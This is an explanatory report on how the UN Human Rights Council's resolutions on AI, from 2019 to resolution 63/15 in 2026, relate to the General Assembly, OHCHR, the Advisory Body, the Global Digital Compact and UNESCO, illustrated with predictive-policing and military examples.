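# The UN Human Rights Council's place in wider UN artificial intelligence governance

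## The Human Rights Council's mandate and the other UN bodies that deal with AI

The United Nations Human Rights Council (the Council) is a body of 47 states that meets in Geneva to debate human rights and adopt resolutions on them. It has passed resolutions touching on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2019. According to La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026), the Council adopted a resolution devoted to AI by consensus on 6 October 2026. This resolution, numbered 63/15, is its first detailed one on the subject.

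Over the same years, other parts of the UN also took up AI. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, passed its own resolutions on AI. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics. The Secretary-General convened a group of advisers, and the Assembly later created a scientific panel and a meeting for governments and other parties. None of these bodies can impose rules on a state that has not agreed to them. Each has its own mandate, which is the task and powers that a resolution or founding text gives it.

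### Creation, membership and powers

The General Assembly created the Council on 15 March 2006, by 170 votes to 4 with 3 abstentions, to replace the Commission on Human Rights. By then the Commission had few defenders, but its critics disagreed about what had gone wrong. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Establishes New Human Rights Council by Vote* (2006), the United States voted against the Council because it thought the text did too little to keep the worst abusers out. Cuba's ambassador blamed the Commission's discredit on American and European double standards, and expected powerful states to go on condemning developing countries through the new Council.

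The UN General Assembly created the Council in 2006 through *Human Rights Council*, resolution 60/251. Under the resolution, the Assembly elects each member by secret ballot and absolute majority. African states hold 13 seats, Asian states 13, Latin American and Caribbean states 8, Western European and other states 7, and Eastern European states 6. Members serve three-year terms and must step down after two in a row. When voting, states are supposed to consider what each candidate has done for human rights. The Assembly can suspend, by a two-thirds vote, a member that commits gross and systematic violations.

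Weighing the candidates has little effect when an election is uncontested. On 13 October 2026 the Assembly filled 15 seats from 15 candidates, according to Xinhua's *15 states elected as members of UN Human Rights Council* (2026). Rights groups complained that states with poor records had won seats without competition, according to the Associated Press' *Human rights groups criticize uncontested election of 15 countries to top UN body* (2026). The United States made much the same objection in 2006.

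Resolution 60/251 gives the Council three main jobs: promoting respect for all human rights, addressing violations and making recommendations about them, and promoting the "mainstreaming" of human rights across the UN system, which means getting other UN bodies to take human rights into account in their own work. The Council may also recommend to the General Assembly how international human rights law should develop. Mainstreaming is probably the most important job for AI, since it gives the Council grounds to comment on what the rest of the UN does. But it gives the Council no power to direct anyone, and the Council cannot fine a state, strike down a law or order a company to withdraw a product.

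### The Council's place under the General Assembly

In UN terms the Council is a "subsidiary organ" of the Assembly, and the phrase has practical consequences. The Council submits a report every year, which passes through the Third Committee, the Assembly's own committee on human rights and social questions. The Assembly's response can be lukewarm: it adopted the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Human Rights Council* (2025), its resolution on that year's report, by 114 votes to 7 with 59 abstentions. The Assembly is also reviewing old mandates across the UN to decide which to renew, merge or retire. The diplomats chairing that exercise have confirmed that it covers the Council's mandates too, according to ISHR's *UN80 member states agree on modalities for review of UN mandates*. (ISHR, the International Service for Human Rights, is a non-governmental organisation that follows the Council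 closely.)

States could have changed this arrangement in July 2026, when a long-postponed review of the Council's status came due. They could have made it a principal organ, equal in rank to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The United Nations' *General Assembly* transcript of 6 July records wide disagreement among the delegations, although they adopted the outcome without a vote. The European Union said that human rights should have the same institutional weight as peace and development. Uruguay agreed, and added that making the Council a principal organ would reduce its overlap with the Third Committee. China answered that the present status and division of powers fully met the Council's needs, and complained that states had politicised its work. The African Group welcomed the certainty of keeping the Council's status unchanged.

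The Council therefore remains a subsidiary organ of the General Assembly, which will not reconsider that status until some time between 2036 and 2041. ISHR's *States miss opportunity to strengthen Human Rights Council at its 20th Anniversary* (2026) argued that a higher status could have given Council resolutions more political weight and better follow-up. That is plausible, but it would not necessarily have made them binding, since the Assembly is a principal organ and most of what it adopts is also advisory.

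### How a resolution comes about

Every Council resolution starts with a state or a small "core group" of states that wants one. Core groups often include states from different regions, and they can include observers, the states without one of the Council's 47 seats. The core group writes a first version, called the zero draft, and then holds "informals", side meetings where delegations go over the text paragraph by paragraph. The Council's rules, set out in its *Institution-building of the United Nations Human Rights Council* (2007), require at least one informal open to all. Contested drafts may need four or more.

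Much of the bargaining concerns single words. *Peacocks & Procedure*, a guide for new delegates (Last and Lee, 2026), gives the example of a state that dislikes a report and asks the core group to replace "welcomes" with "notes". A common compromise is "notes with appreciation". Non-governmental organisations can usually attend and often speak, according to the ISHR Academy, though only states decide what goes into the text.

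The core group then formally submits ("tables") the draft, usually in the second-to-last week of a session. Other states can co-sponsor it. They can also table "hostile" amendments, which the core group does not want, but the Council rejects most of these. Before the Council acts on the draft, the secretariat explains what it would cost.

From that point only the 47 members take part, except when an observer introduces its own draft or answers as the country concerned. If no member asks for a vote, the Council adopts the text by consensus, as it does most resolutions. If a member asks for one, the draft needs a simple majority of those voting yes or no, and a tie defeats it. Defeats are very rare. The Council first rejected a resolution in 2021, according to UN Today, a magazine that covers the organisation.

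When the Human Rights Council adopts a text on AI by consensus, it means that no member objected strongly enough to force a vote. A member can join the consensus while "disassociating" itself from particular paragraphs. Consensus therefore does not show that all 47 member governments intend to carry out the text.

A Council resolution can request a report, a panel discussion or a new expert, but the UN has been short of cash for several years and may lack the money for the work. In 2024 the Council postponed a long list of activities that its support staff could not afford. By mid-2026 budget cuts had halved the UN human rights office's monitoring work, according to *Key highlights* (2026), an account of the Council's June session by the civil society alliance CIVICUS. The report on AI that the Council requested in October 2026 will presumably have to compete for the same staff.

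### Six bodies that often pass for "the UN"

At least six bodies do the UN's human rights work, and a statement's weight depends a good deal on which of them made it. News stories tend to attribute all of this work to "the UN", and sometimes to the Council.

People most often confuse the Council with the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), a staff office within the UN Secretariat. OHCHR staff run the Council's meetings and write many of the reports it requests, but the General Assembly, not the Council, approves the High Commissioner's appointment. In July 2026 the Assembly approved Volker Türk's reappointment until October 2030 by 144 votes to 10, with 13 abstentions (Xinhua, *UN General Assembly approves reappointment of Volker Türk as UN human rights chief*, 2026). OHCHR's 2021 report on AI and privacy gave the High Commissioner's view, and no state had voted on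 its findings.

The Council appoints independent experts, known as special procedures, to report on a theme or a country. They hold titles such as Special Rapporteur and serve in a personal capacity for at most six years. Their reports can address a subject well before states do. The Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression presented a report on AI to the General Assembly in 2018, a year before the Council's first resolution on new technologies, according to Digital Watch's *Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, an online guide to digital policy.

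The Council elects the 18 experts on its Advisory Committee. The Committee works as a think tank, produces studies only when the Council requests them, and may not adopt resolutions. Last and Lee, who have both served at the Council for years, think too many of the Committee's members are weak. The Committee's name is easily confused with that of the Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which has no link to the Council.

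The treaty bodies are separate from the Council. They are ten committees of independent experts that monitor how states carry out the main human rights treaties and publish guidance on what those treaties require. In 2020, one of them, the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, published guidance on racial profiling by police, including profiling by algorithm.

In the Universal Periodic Review, governments examine each UN member about once every five years and make recommendations, which the reviewed state may support or merely note. For instance, a government could use the review to raise another's use of facial recognition, but the reviewed state could decline the advice.

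### Binding treaties and soft law

A human rights treaty binds the states that have joined it. States that have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for example, must respect privacy whether a police officer reads someone's letters or a computer system scans their messages. This duty applies to the use of AI even though the treaty dates from 1966 and does not mention it.

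A Council resolution is soft law, an agreed text that guides states without legally binding them. It can spell out how an existing duty applies to something new. Since 2012, for example, the Council has repeatedly affirmed that the rights people have offline also apply online. This made it harder for a government to argue that its treaty duties do not cover the internet, although it created no new right. Resolutions on AI work in the same way.

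An interpretation of a treaty adds little for a state that never joined it. China has signed but not ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, and the United States has signed but not ratified its companion covenant on economic, social and cultural rights. A Council resolution therefore lacks part of its treaty basis for two of the countries that matter most in AI. Some rights bind all states through customary law, which grows out of consistent state practice, but states disagree about which rights those are.

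No court enforces a Human Rights Council resolution, and it is up to each government to carry it out. The Universal Periodic Review offers some follow-up, since it covers the treaties a state has joined as well as its voluntary pledges. Beyond that, soft law like this has effect mainly when national courts, legislators, campaigners or other UN bodies use it.

### The Guiding Principles and companies

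Private companies build most advanced AI, but human rights treaties bind states. The UN addresses that gap mainly through its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. John Ruggie, the Secretary-General's special representative, drafted the 31 principles, and the Council endorsed them in 2011.

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies through laws, regulation and courts. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, whatever their size and even where the local government fails to meet its own duty. People harmed by a business should have access to a remedy through a court or an effective complaints process.

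The company's part centres on human rights due diligence, the continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for harm to human rights from its activities. A firm that sells software for screening job applicants, for example, would check whether the software rejects some groups unfairly, fix or withdraw it if so, keep measuring whether the fix worked, and report publicly on what it did. How much it must do depends on its connection to the harm. If the firm caused or contributed to the discrimination, it should stop and help to remedy the harm. If its only link is through a customer's conduct, the principles expect it to use whatever influence it has over that customer.

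The Guiding Principles are soft law too, so a company that ignores them breaks no law unless national law imposes similar duties. Their strength is that they already provided a common standard when AI became a pressing subject. OHCHR's B-Tech project applies the principles to technology companies and includes work on generative AI. In 2022, the High Commissioner presented a report to the Council on applying the principles to technology companies.

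### The UN's AI processes compared

The table compares the Council with the other UN bodies and agreements that deal with AI. The Secretary-General set up the Advisory Body, as the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page notes. According to Digital Watch's *Advancing global digital cooperation and AI innovation across the UN system*, all 193 member states negotiated the Compact, which called for both the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and states will review it in 2027. The entries differ in membership but hardly in legal force. The Council is the only body of states in the table that doesn't give every member of its parent organisation a vote.

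| Body or agreement | Founding text | Who sits on it | What it produces | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Council | Assembly resolution 60/251 (2006) | 47 elected states | Resolutions, requests for reports, expert appointments | Soft law |
| General Assembly | UN Charter (1945) | All 193 member states | Resolutions; new UN bodies | Soft law for states; binding on internal UN matters such as the budget |
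| High-Level Advisory Body on AI (Advisory Body) | Secretary-General's decision (2023) | Experts chosen by the Secretary-General | "Governing AI for Humanity" (2024) | None; advice |
| Global Digital Compact (the Compact) | Pact for the Future (2024) | No standing body; 193 states negotiated it | Shared commitments on digital cooperation | Soft law |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (Scientific Panel) | Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025) | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Scientific assessments | None; evidence for policymakers |
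| Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Global Dialogue) | Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025) | Governments and other parties | Discussion and co-chairs' summaries | None |
| UNESCO | UNESCO Constitution (1945) | UNESCO's member states | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | Soft law |

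## What the Council has said about AI in resolutions and reports

Most of the Council's work on AI comes from a series of resolutions called "New and emerging digital technologies and human rights". The Council has adopted one every two years since 2019. South Korea leads the core group behind them, which also includes Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco and Singapore. The first two resolutions do not contain the words "artificial intelligence". The third, adopted in 2023, was the first in the series to address AI, three years before resolution 63/15.

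### The first two resolutions, 2019 and 2021

The series began in 2019 with resolution 41/11, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights*, which members adopted without a vote. In it, states conceded that they did not fully understand how rapid technological change would affect human rights. They listed possible benefits, such as help for people with disabilities, but did not name any particular right at risk.

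The Council asked its Advisory Committee for a report on the opportunities and dangers of AI, including an inventory of what the UN was already doing, and scheduled a panel discussion. The Committee got no extra money for the report.

States were more specific about the dangers in resolution 47/23, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2021). They named equality, freedom of expression, peaceful assembly, association, privacy and the right to a remedy as rights at risk. They also listed internet shutdowns, censorship and unlawful surveillance among the problems with responses to COVID-19. This is the only resolution in the series that members have voted on, with 44 in favour, none against, and China, Eritrea and Venezuela abstaining.

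The Council asked OHCHR to hold two expert consultations and report on each. One led to the 2022 report on technology companies and the Guiding Principles. The other dealt with technical standards, the specifications that engineers agree on so that products from different makers work together. For example, a standard for facial recognition might determine what data a system stores about each person, so engineers could settle a privacy question before legislators considered it. OHCHR (2023) recommended ways to bring human rights into the work of standards bodies.

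### The turn to AI in 2023

AI became the main new subject in July 2023, when the UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 53/29, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights*. The Council only "highlights the importance" of safeguards across an AI system's life cycle, from design to use, which in UN drafting is weaker than calling on states to adopt them. The safeguards include human rights impact assessments, human oversight, legal responsibility for harm, and decisions that people can understand. They also include accurate, representative training data that is audited for bias, and national regulators with the capacity to enforce the rules.

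The hardest question in the negotiations was whether to ban any AI applications. In 2021, OHCHR had recommended banning those that are incompatible with human rights law, and campaigners wanted the Council to follow. According to *Guardrails and coordination on AI* (2023), an assessment by Global Partners Digital, a digital rights group that gave input to the negotiations, states settled on a weaker compromise. They agreed that "certain applications of artificial intelligence present an unacceptable risk to human rights", but didn't specify which. They listed facial recognition, profiling, behavioural prediction and the scoring of individuals only as uses that can carry "serious risks" without safeguards.

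The Council also asked OHCHR to expand its expertise on digital technology and to advise, on request, governments and, "as appropriate, all relevant United Nations organizations and bodies". This advice is the Council's most direct link to the rest of the UN's work on AI. For example, a UN agency drafting guidance on AI in schools could ask OHCHR to check the draft against human rights law.

The link is weak, though, because the request covers only OHCHR. No other agency has to seek the advice or follow it, and OHCHR's capacity depends on a budget that the General Assembly controls. Global Partners Digital also warned that OHCHR could duplicate other UN initiatives in what it called an overcrowded field.

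In resolution 53/29, the Council asked OHCHR for two more reports. The first, completed in 2024, mapped everything the UN's human rights bodies had already said about digital technology. The second, presented in 2025, returned to the subject of technology companies, with a focus on AI.

The Council adopted the 2023 resolution by consensus, but China and India disassociated themselves from it, according to Manila Bulletin's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency*. China's representative complained of "controversial content". India had voted for the 2021 text, so the series lost an earlier supporter when it turned to AI.

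### Coordination in 2025

By 2025 the sponsors were concerned that the UN's own work on digital technology was poorly coordinated, overlapping, contradictory and weakly implemented, as South Korea's ambassador told members when introducing resolution 59/11 (UN Human Rights Council, *Summary record of the 31st meeting*, 2025). The Council responded by ordering regular meetings between UN human rights bodies and other UN entities that work on digital technology, a legal study of what states and companies must do, and a meeting open to governments, businesses, academics and civil society. These measures would cost $107,200, and Germany praised the sponsors for limiting the expense.

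The 2025 text also brought back a version of the ban that states had avoided two years earlier. Its wording, which Czechia welcomed, came from General Assembly resolution 78/213 and called on governments and others to refrain from using AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. The wording is somewhat circular, since a use that cannot comply with the law is already unlawful, and each government still decides which applications cannot comply.

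More than 60 states co-sponsored the resolution, according to *UN Human Rights Council Adopts ROK-led Resolution* (South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). China joined the consensus this time but objected to the rules for non-governmental organisations at the planned meeting and to language that it said not everyone had agreed on.

Coordination was a real problem partly because the Council deals with AI and related technologies in other resolutions too, each with its own sponsors and follow-up:

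- **Privacy.** A resolution on privacy, 42/15, led to OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), the report on AI that recommended the bans.
- **Human rights defenders.** Norway led a 2025 resolution on the digital threats that activists face, including biometric technologies and spyware, according to ARTICLE 19's *UN*. Delegations needed 12 informal sessions to agree on it, as ISHR's *HRC58* reports, and it ordered three regional workshops and another report from OHCHR.
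- **Freedom of expression.** The Council asked OHCHR to consult UNESCO and others for a study of new threats to free expression, including the misuse of AI, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution*.
- **Women and girls.** On the day it adopted resolution 63/15, the Council also adopted its first resolution on protecting the rights of women and girls in digital technology, La Télé reported.

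### Two studies of what governments and companies owe

On 18 June 2026 OHCHR published the legal study that the Council had ordered a year earlier, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. OHCHR argued that states have their own due diligence duty under general international law, although UN discussions of due diligence usually concern companies.

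García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age* sets out the argument that a state must take reasonable care to prevent harm that it knows about or ought to know about. OHCHR traced this rule to the Trail Smelter case, in which fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged land in the United States, and the Corfu Channel case, in which mines in Albanian waters struck British warships. It also relied heavily on a 2025 opinion on climate change by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which called for risk assessment based on the best available science. Since researchers have already documented biased and faulty AI systems, a government can no longer claim that harm from them is unforeseeable.

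AI makes the duty harder to carry out. Systems can be opaque, particularly when several AI agents interact, and a small error rate can quickly affect a whole population. AI systems depend on large amounts of personal data, and their supply chains cross many borders, so no single state oversees a whole system. In OHCHR's view, these difficulties call for more care from states.

CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* describes OHCHR's recommendations. If a welfare office wanted to buy software to flag suspicious benefit claims, the recommendations would require a human rights assessment involving affected people, and continued monitoring once the software was running. The contract would need human rights safeguards, and the office would list the software in a public register. Claimants could contest a decision and have a person review it. If the office could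 not control the risks, it should not use the software. OHCHR applied the same precaution to policing, border control and military uses.

This goes well beyond anything states have agreed in a Council resolution, and a reluctant government would have grounds to resist it. The smelter and Corfu cases concerned harm to another state, not to a state's own population, and the climate opinion is advisory and comes from a regional court. García Salamanca also points out that OHCHR proposed no way to enforce the duties against states that lack the will or the technical capacity, and ended by inviting them to use its advisory services.

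A year earlier, the Council had received *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) from one of its special procedures, the Working Group on Business and Human Rights. The study deals with governments and businesses that buy or use AI systems but do not build them. Most organisations that use AI are in this group, and many of them have barely begun to think about its effects on human rights. The Working Group drew on more than 75 written submissions, as well as interviews and consultations. The study concentrates on "narrow" AI, meaning systems that perform a specific task, so it says less about the general-purpose agents that have since become common.

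The Working Group counted over 1,000 AI-related standards and more than 50 sets of governance principles, but found large gaps in the law on procurement and deployment. Binding rules are becoming more common but also have gaps. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, allows companies to export systems that it bans within the EU.

The experts were blunter about surveillance than states have been. In a statement on ReliefWeb, they called for "clear red lines" against remote real-time facial recognition, mass surveillance and predictive policing. They also said that a business cannot outsource its human rights responsibilities to the firm that sold it the system. According to the Geneva Centre's *Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025), when they presented the study to the Council, they asked businesses to disclose their use of AI and its risks, and to set up complaints procedures.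 They also wanted to shift the burden of proof to AI providers. This could matter more in practice than many of the other proposals, because a rejected job applicant, for example, usually cannot inspect the software.

### Resolution 63/15

AI was a main focus of the Council's session in September and October 2026, according to a Swiss statement republished in Ziegler's *The impact of AI on human rights* (2026). Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reported that Volker Türk opened the session by calling for AI "red lines" and that governments brought competing proposals. On 6 October the Council adopted resolution 63/15 without a vote.

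Yuval Shany, a fellow at Oxford University, summarises the resolution in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*. The resolution has a long preamble, which gives states' reasons and cites earlier texts, and 23 operative paragraphs, which set out the Council's position and requests. Thirteen states from four UN regions co-sponsored it, although this count may leave out states that signed on late. The 2025 resolution had at least 60 co-sponsors.

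In the preamble, states cited the two main human rights covenants, the Guiding Principles, earlier Council resolutions and the UNESCO Recommendation. They also cited the Global Digital Compact, the Scientific Panel's preliminary report and the 2026 Global Dialogue. In 2023 the Council had already noted the UNESCO Recommendation and the negotiations on the Compact, but the Panel and the Dialogue did not yet exist. By citing them, the Council treats these newer UN processes as part of the background to its own work.

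States named these rights and interests as being at risk from AI, explicitly or by implication:

- equality and freedom from discrimination, including through profiling
- privacy
- freedom of opinion and expression, including access to information
- participation in public affairs
- freedom from violence and harm
- decent working conditions
- a clean, healthy and sustainable environment

They also worried about gaps between and within countries, about children and victims of racism, and about languages with little training data. But they listed benefits for health, education, research and development.

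In the operative paragraphs, the Council reaffirmed that international law applies to AI at every stage, from design to governance. It called on states to consider human rights when they write their own AI rules and to take "appropriate measures" against harm, while allowing for different national circumstances and capacities. It said that states and businesses should use due diligence and impact assessments to find and deal with harm. In the preamble, states supported technology transfer and access to open models, so that developing countries can take a full part in discussions of AI.

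La Télé reported two firmer demands: a ban on any application that does not respect human rights, and human control of every decision in which AI plays a part. The ban probably resembles the 2025 wording, and La Télé's report names no use that it would cover. Read literally, the demand for human control would apply even to minor automated decisions, such as spam filtering. The preamble wording Shany quotes is looser, calling for "meaningful human oversight" without specifying which decisions need it.

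The Council will follow up with a discussion on AI in June 2027, the same month as a global AI summit in Geneva, and OHCHR is to deliver a report in about a year.

### Criticism of resolution 63/15

Shany welcomes the resolution but finds that it "falls short in several ways". Civil society groups gave a more detailed assessment in ISHR's *HRC63* (2026). They were pleased that states recognised AI's effects on economic, social and cultural rights, its possible harm to the environment, and the concentration of the wealth it creates. The point about environmental harm is new, since in 2023 the Council mentioned the environment only as something AI could help to protect. It had already listed economic, social and cultural rights among those at risk.

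The groups mainly regretted that states said too little about AI-enabled surveillance and about the freedoms of assembly and association. The resolution mentions privacy and profiling, and someone who fears being tracked at a protest could rely on both. But Shany's list of rights omits assembly and association, although states had named both freedoms in the 2021 and 2023 resolutions on digital technology. States also had material on the subject, since the agenda of the Council's June 2026 session included a Special Rapporteur's report on how digital surveillance erodes these freedoms, according to CADE's *Human Rights Council (HRC) 62nd session*.

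They also wanted stronger language on how AI worsens the position of historically marginalised groups. States did mention people in vulnerable and marginalised situations, especially children and victims of racism. States had gone into more detail in 2023, when they named Indigenous Peoples, religious and linguistic minorities, people in rural areas and the poor, and asked for training data to be audited for bias.

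The weaker passages may have been needed to reach consensus, since China and India had distanced themselves from the 2023 text. But the older resolutions still stand, and states cited past Council resolutions in the new preamble, so a campaigner who needs agreed UN language on facial recognition or the right to protest can still use the 2023 wording.

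## Human rights in the Assembly's 2024 resolutions, the Advisory Body's report, the Compact and the UNESCO Recommendation

The five main UN texts on AI from outside the Council all contain commitments to human rights. Only two mention specific work for the UN human rights office, and one of those is a set of expert proposals that no state has to follow.

### Who wrote the texts, and why

UNESCO's member states adopted the earliest of the five documents, the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, in November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. UNESCO published it in 2022. The states wanted a shared ethical framework that governments could turn into laws and policies, and they paid particular attention to UNESCO's fields of education, science, culture and communication. They recommended that governments apply it "on a voluntary basis".

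The UN General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI was 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The United States led it with the backing of more than 120 other states, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024 (Mishra, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024). Its main purpose was to use AI to reach the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims on poverty, health, education and other subjects that states set for 2030.

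China introduced the second resolution, 78/311, according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024). The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), as the resolution is titled, calls for more training, infrastructure, finance and technology transfer for developing countries. The Assembly took up both resolutions under an agenda item on economic and social development, which probably helps explain why human rights are a secondary subject in each.

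The Advisory Body consisted of 39 experts from 33 countries, who served for a year from October 2023, according to the UN. Their final report was the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). One of their main complaints was that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. They made seven recommendations:

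1. an independent scientific panel on AI
2. a policy dialogue between governments and other parties, twice a year
3. an exchange where standards bodies, companies and others compare AI standards
4. a network of centres that offer training, computing power and data
5. a global fund for countries that cannot afford these things
6. a framework for governing the data that developers use to train AI
7. a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

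The Advisory Body considered a new international AI agency with enforcement powers but did not recommend one, because it saw little support for the idea among states.

States adopted the UN's *Global Digital Compact* in the same month as the Advisory Body published its report. The Compact covers digital technology in general. Its third objective is a digital space that "respects, protects and promotes human rights", and its fifth and last is AI governance.

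### What the texts say about human rights

Resolution 78/265 has the firmer wording of the two Assembly texts. It calls on governments to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that are impossible to operate within human rights law or that create "undue risks" for people's rights. Like the Council's 2025 wording, the first condition mostly restates existing law. The second goes further, because an arguably lawful system might still be too risky to use, but the resolution does not define "undue".

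States put most of the practical safeguards in weaker language. The resolution "encourages" governments, "where appropriate", to promote impact assessments, explanations of automated decisions, human oversight and redress. A government that ignored all of these could say they did not suit its national priorities.

In the Chinese-led resolution 78/311, states agreed that human rights "must be respected" and that national AI plans should respect them. The most concrete measure is a call for governments to counteract racism, discrimination and "other forms of algorithmic bias". But states also reaffirmed the American-led resolution 78/265 in the preamble, so a government that relies on 78/311 cannot easily reject 78/265.

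The Advisory Body wrote that human rights "must be at the centre of AI governance". One of its five guiding principles was to anchor AI governance in the UN Charter, human rights law and other agreed commitments, and this principle drew the strongest support in consultations with governments, companies, academics and civil society. It also suggested that the scientific panel use human rights law as a "compass" for deciding which risks matter. It was more cautious about training data, where its proposed framework would not prescribe how existing rights apply internationally.

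In the Compact, states promised to uphold human rights law throughout the life cycle of digital technologies. They also committed to safeguards that include human rights due diligence, oversight and remedies. These commitments come under the Compact's human rights objective and apply to digital technology generally, so they cover AI.

The UNESCO Recommendation differs in covering ethics as well as law. In a flyer, UNESCO describes it as protecting existing rights in binding law and anticipating "moral obligations yet to be codified". A legal right gives a person a claim, so someone whose messages the police read unlawfully can, in many countries, take the police to court. Ethical principles can apply even where nobody has such a claim. If a care home replaced most of its staff with chatbots, for example, residents might lose much of their human contact. Even if the home broke no law, this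 would raise an ethical concern about social interaction, which the Recommendation covers.

Ethics therefore covers more, but there are fewer ways to enforce it. A government might also offer an ethics review instead of meeting its legal duties. UNESCO's member states tried to prevent this by writing that action under the Recommendation must comply with human rights obligations.

Two assessment tools accompany the Recommendation. The Readiness Assessment Methodology identifies gaps in a country's preparation for AI. The Ethical Impact Assessment examines a particular AI system and its likely effects on people. A government could use the first to find out whether it has a competent regulator, and the second to decide whether a hospital should buy a diagnostic program.

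None of the five texts is binding, though much of the human rights law they refer to is. The Advisory Body listed 27 UN-related instruments that may apply to AI, 23 of them binding, including the main human rights treaties. It also listed 29 documents specifically about AI, none of them binding.

### A police force buys prediction software

Suppose a city's police force buys software that scores residents by how likely they are to commit a crime. The software is trained on old arrest records, and officers visit the people with the highest scores. If the police used to arrest people in one neighbourhood more often than elsewhere for the same conduct, its residents will tend to get higher scores. The extra visits may lead to more arrests there, which will seem to confirm the predictions.

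The table shows what the police and the supplier should do under each text.

| Text | The police | The supplier |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation | Assess the ethical impact; avoid social scoring and mass surveillance | Follow the same values and principles |
| Resolution 78/265 | Stop using the software if it cannot comply with human rights law or poses undue risks; where appropriate, check for bias, explain decisions and offer redress | Obey the law and act in line with the Guiding Principles |
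| Resolution 78/311 | Counteract racism and algorithmic bias | No specific human rights responsibility |
| *Governing AI for Humanity* | No specific steps, though the experts list predictive policing as a risk | No specific steps |
| The Compact | Put safeguards in place, including due diligence, oversight and remedies | Apply the Guiding Principles |

Resolution 78/265 would probably be the most useful text for a resident who objected to the software. The resident could argue that adjustment cannot make predictions from biased arrests fair, so the police cannot lawfully use the software. The police might answer that an officer reviews every score and that an audit found no bias. The resolution does not settle which side is right or specify who should decide.

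The UNESCO Recommendation explicitly bans social scoring and mass surveillance, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI*. It is debatable whether either ban covers this software. Social scoring usually means rating people's general behaviour and rewarding or punishing them in unrelated parts of their lives. A crime score based on debts, friendships and missed school days would come fairly close to that, while one based only on past convictions would be easier to defend.

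The Advisory Body named predictive policing as a threat to the presumption of innocence and wrote that the growing use of AI in law enforcement raised concerns about due process and accountability. In its poll of 348 AI experts, 65% were concerned or very concerned about governments using AI in ways that harm individuals, such as mass surveillance. But its recommendations focused on building international institutions and would not directly stop police forces from buying AI systems. The Council's Working Group on Business and Human Rights went further the following year, calling for a red line against predictive policing.

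A foreign government might give software to a developing country's police force as aid. Global Partners Digital (2024), commenting on the first draft of the Compact, warned that states might transfer digital technology in ways that violate human rights law. The concern applies at least as well to resolution 78/311. Its paragraph on technology transfer directs donors to consider the recipient's "national needs, policies and priorities" but does not mention human rights. The general statement that human rights must be respected appears elsewhere in the resolution.

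All five texts support the view that the police should respect human rights when they use AI. They differ mainly in how much detail they give about what that involves and about the supplier. None bans predictive policing by name or gives the resident a new place to complain, so the resident would have to rely on national courts or existing human rights bodies.

### The same software in an army

The supplier might also adapt the software for an army, which would use it to predict who belongs to an armed group and to choose targets. A wrong score would then have much worse consequences, but fewer of the texts would apply.

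Both Assembly resolutions exclude military AI. Resolution 78/265 limits the term "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI to systems "in the non-military domain", and 78/311 states that it "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". If a company sold the same program to a police force and an army, the resolutions would therefore offer guidance only on the police contract.

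The Compact offers little help with military AI either. States dealt with that subject in a different part of the Pact for the Future, the agreement to which the Compact is annexed, and promised to keep assessing its risks. A defence ministry could reasonably argue that states did not write the Compact with targeting software in mind.

The UNESCO Recommendation has no comparable military exclusion in its statement of scope, which lists "dual use" among the ethical issues that AI raises. It also includes the principle that people should not, as a rule, leave life-and-death decisions to AI systems, which is directly relevant to military targeting. But UNESCO's member states limited the Recommendation to matters within UNESCO's mandate, which does not obviously cover armies.

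The Advisory Body's report was the most direct on military AI. It said that AI should not automate decisions to kill, and that states should not use military AI that does not fully comply with human rights law and international humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict. It also urged states to act on a call for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. But it proposed that the new AI office focus on civilian uses, which left its strongest statements on military AI without an institution to support them.

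Human rights treaties still apply when an army uses AI, although in war they operate alongside humanitarian law. OHCHR took this view in its 2026 study for the Council, which, as CADE noted, covered high-risk military uses as well as public services. The study gave the Council advice on military AI, which the Assembly left out of both its 2024 resolutions.

### The role of the Council and OHCHR

These texts mention the Council mainly as the source of earlier documents. The UNESCO Recommendation's preamble cites two of the Council's 2019 resolutions, one on privacy and one on new technologies. Resolution 78/265 mentions the Council's endorsement of the Guiding Principles and takes note of OHCHR's work on AI. Resolution 78/311 mentions neither the Council nor OHCHR.

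The Advisory Body made more use of the Council's work. It found that the organisations that write technical standards pay too little attention to human rights, citing Council resolution 53/29 and an OHCHR report, and used this finding in its case for the standards exchange. The Council's work therefore had a modest influence on another UN process.

The texts give the two bodies even less to do. UNESCO oversees its own Recommendation. In resolution 78/265, states called on all parts of the UN system to improve their response to AI "within their respective mandates and resources", which applies to OHCHR and every other UN office alike.

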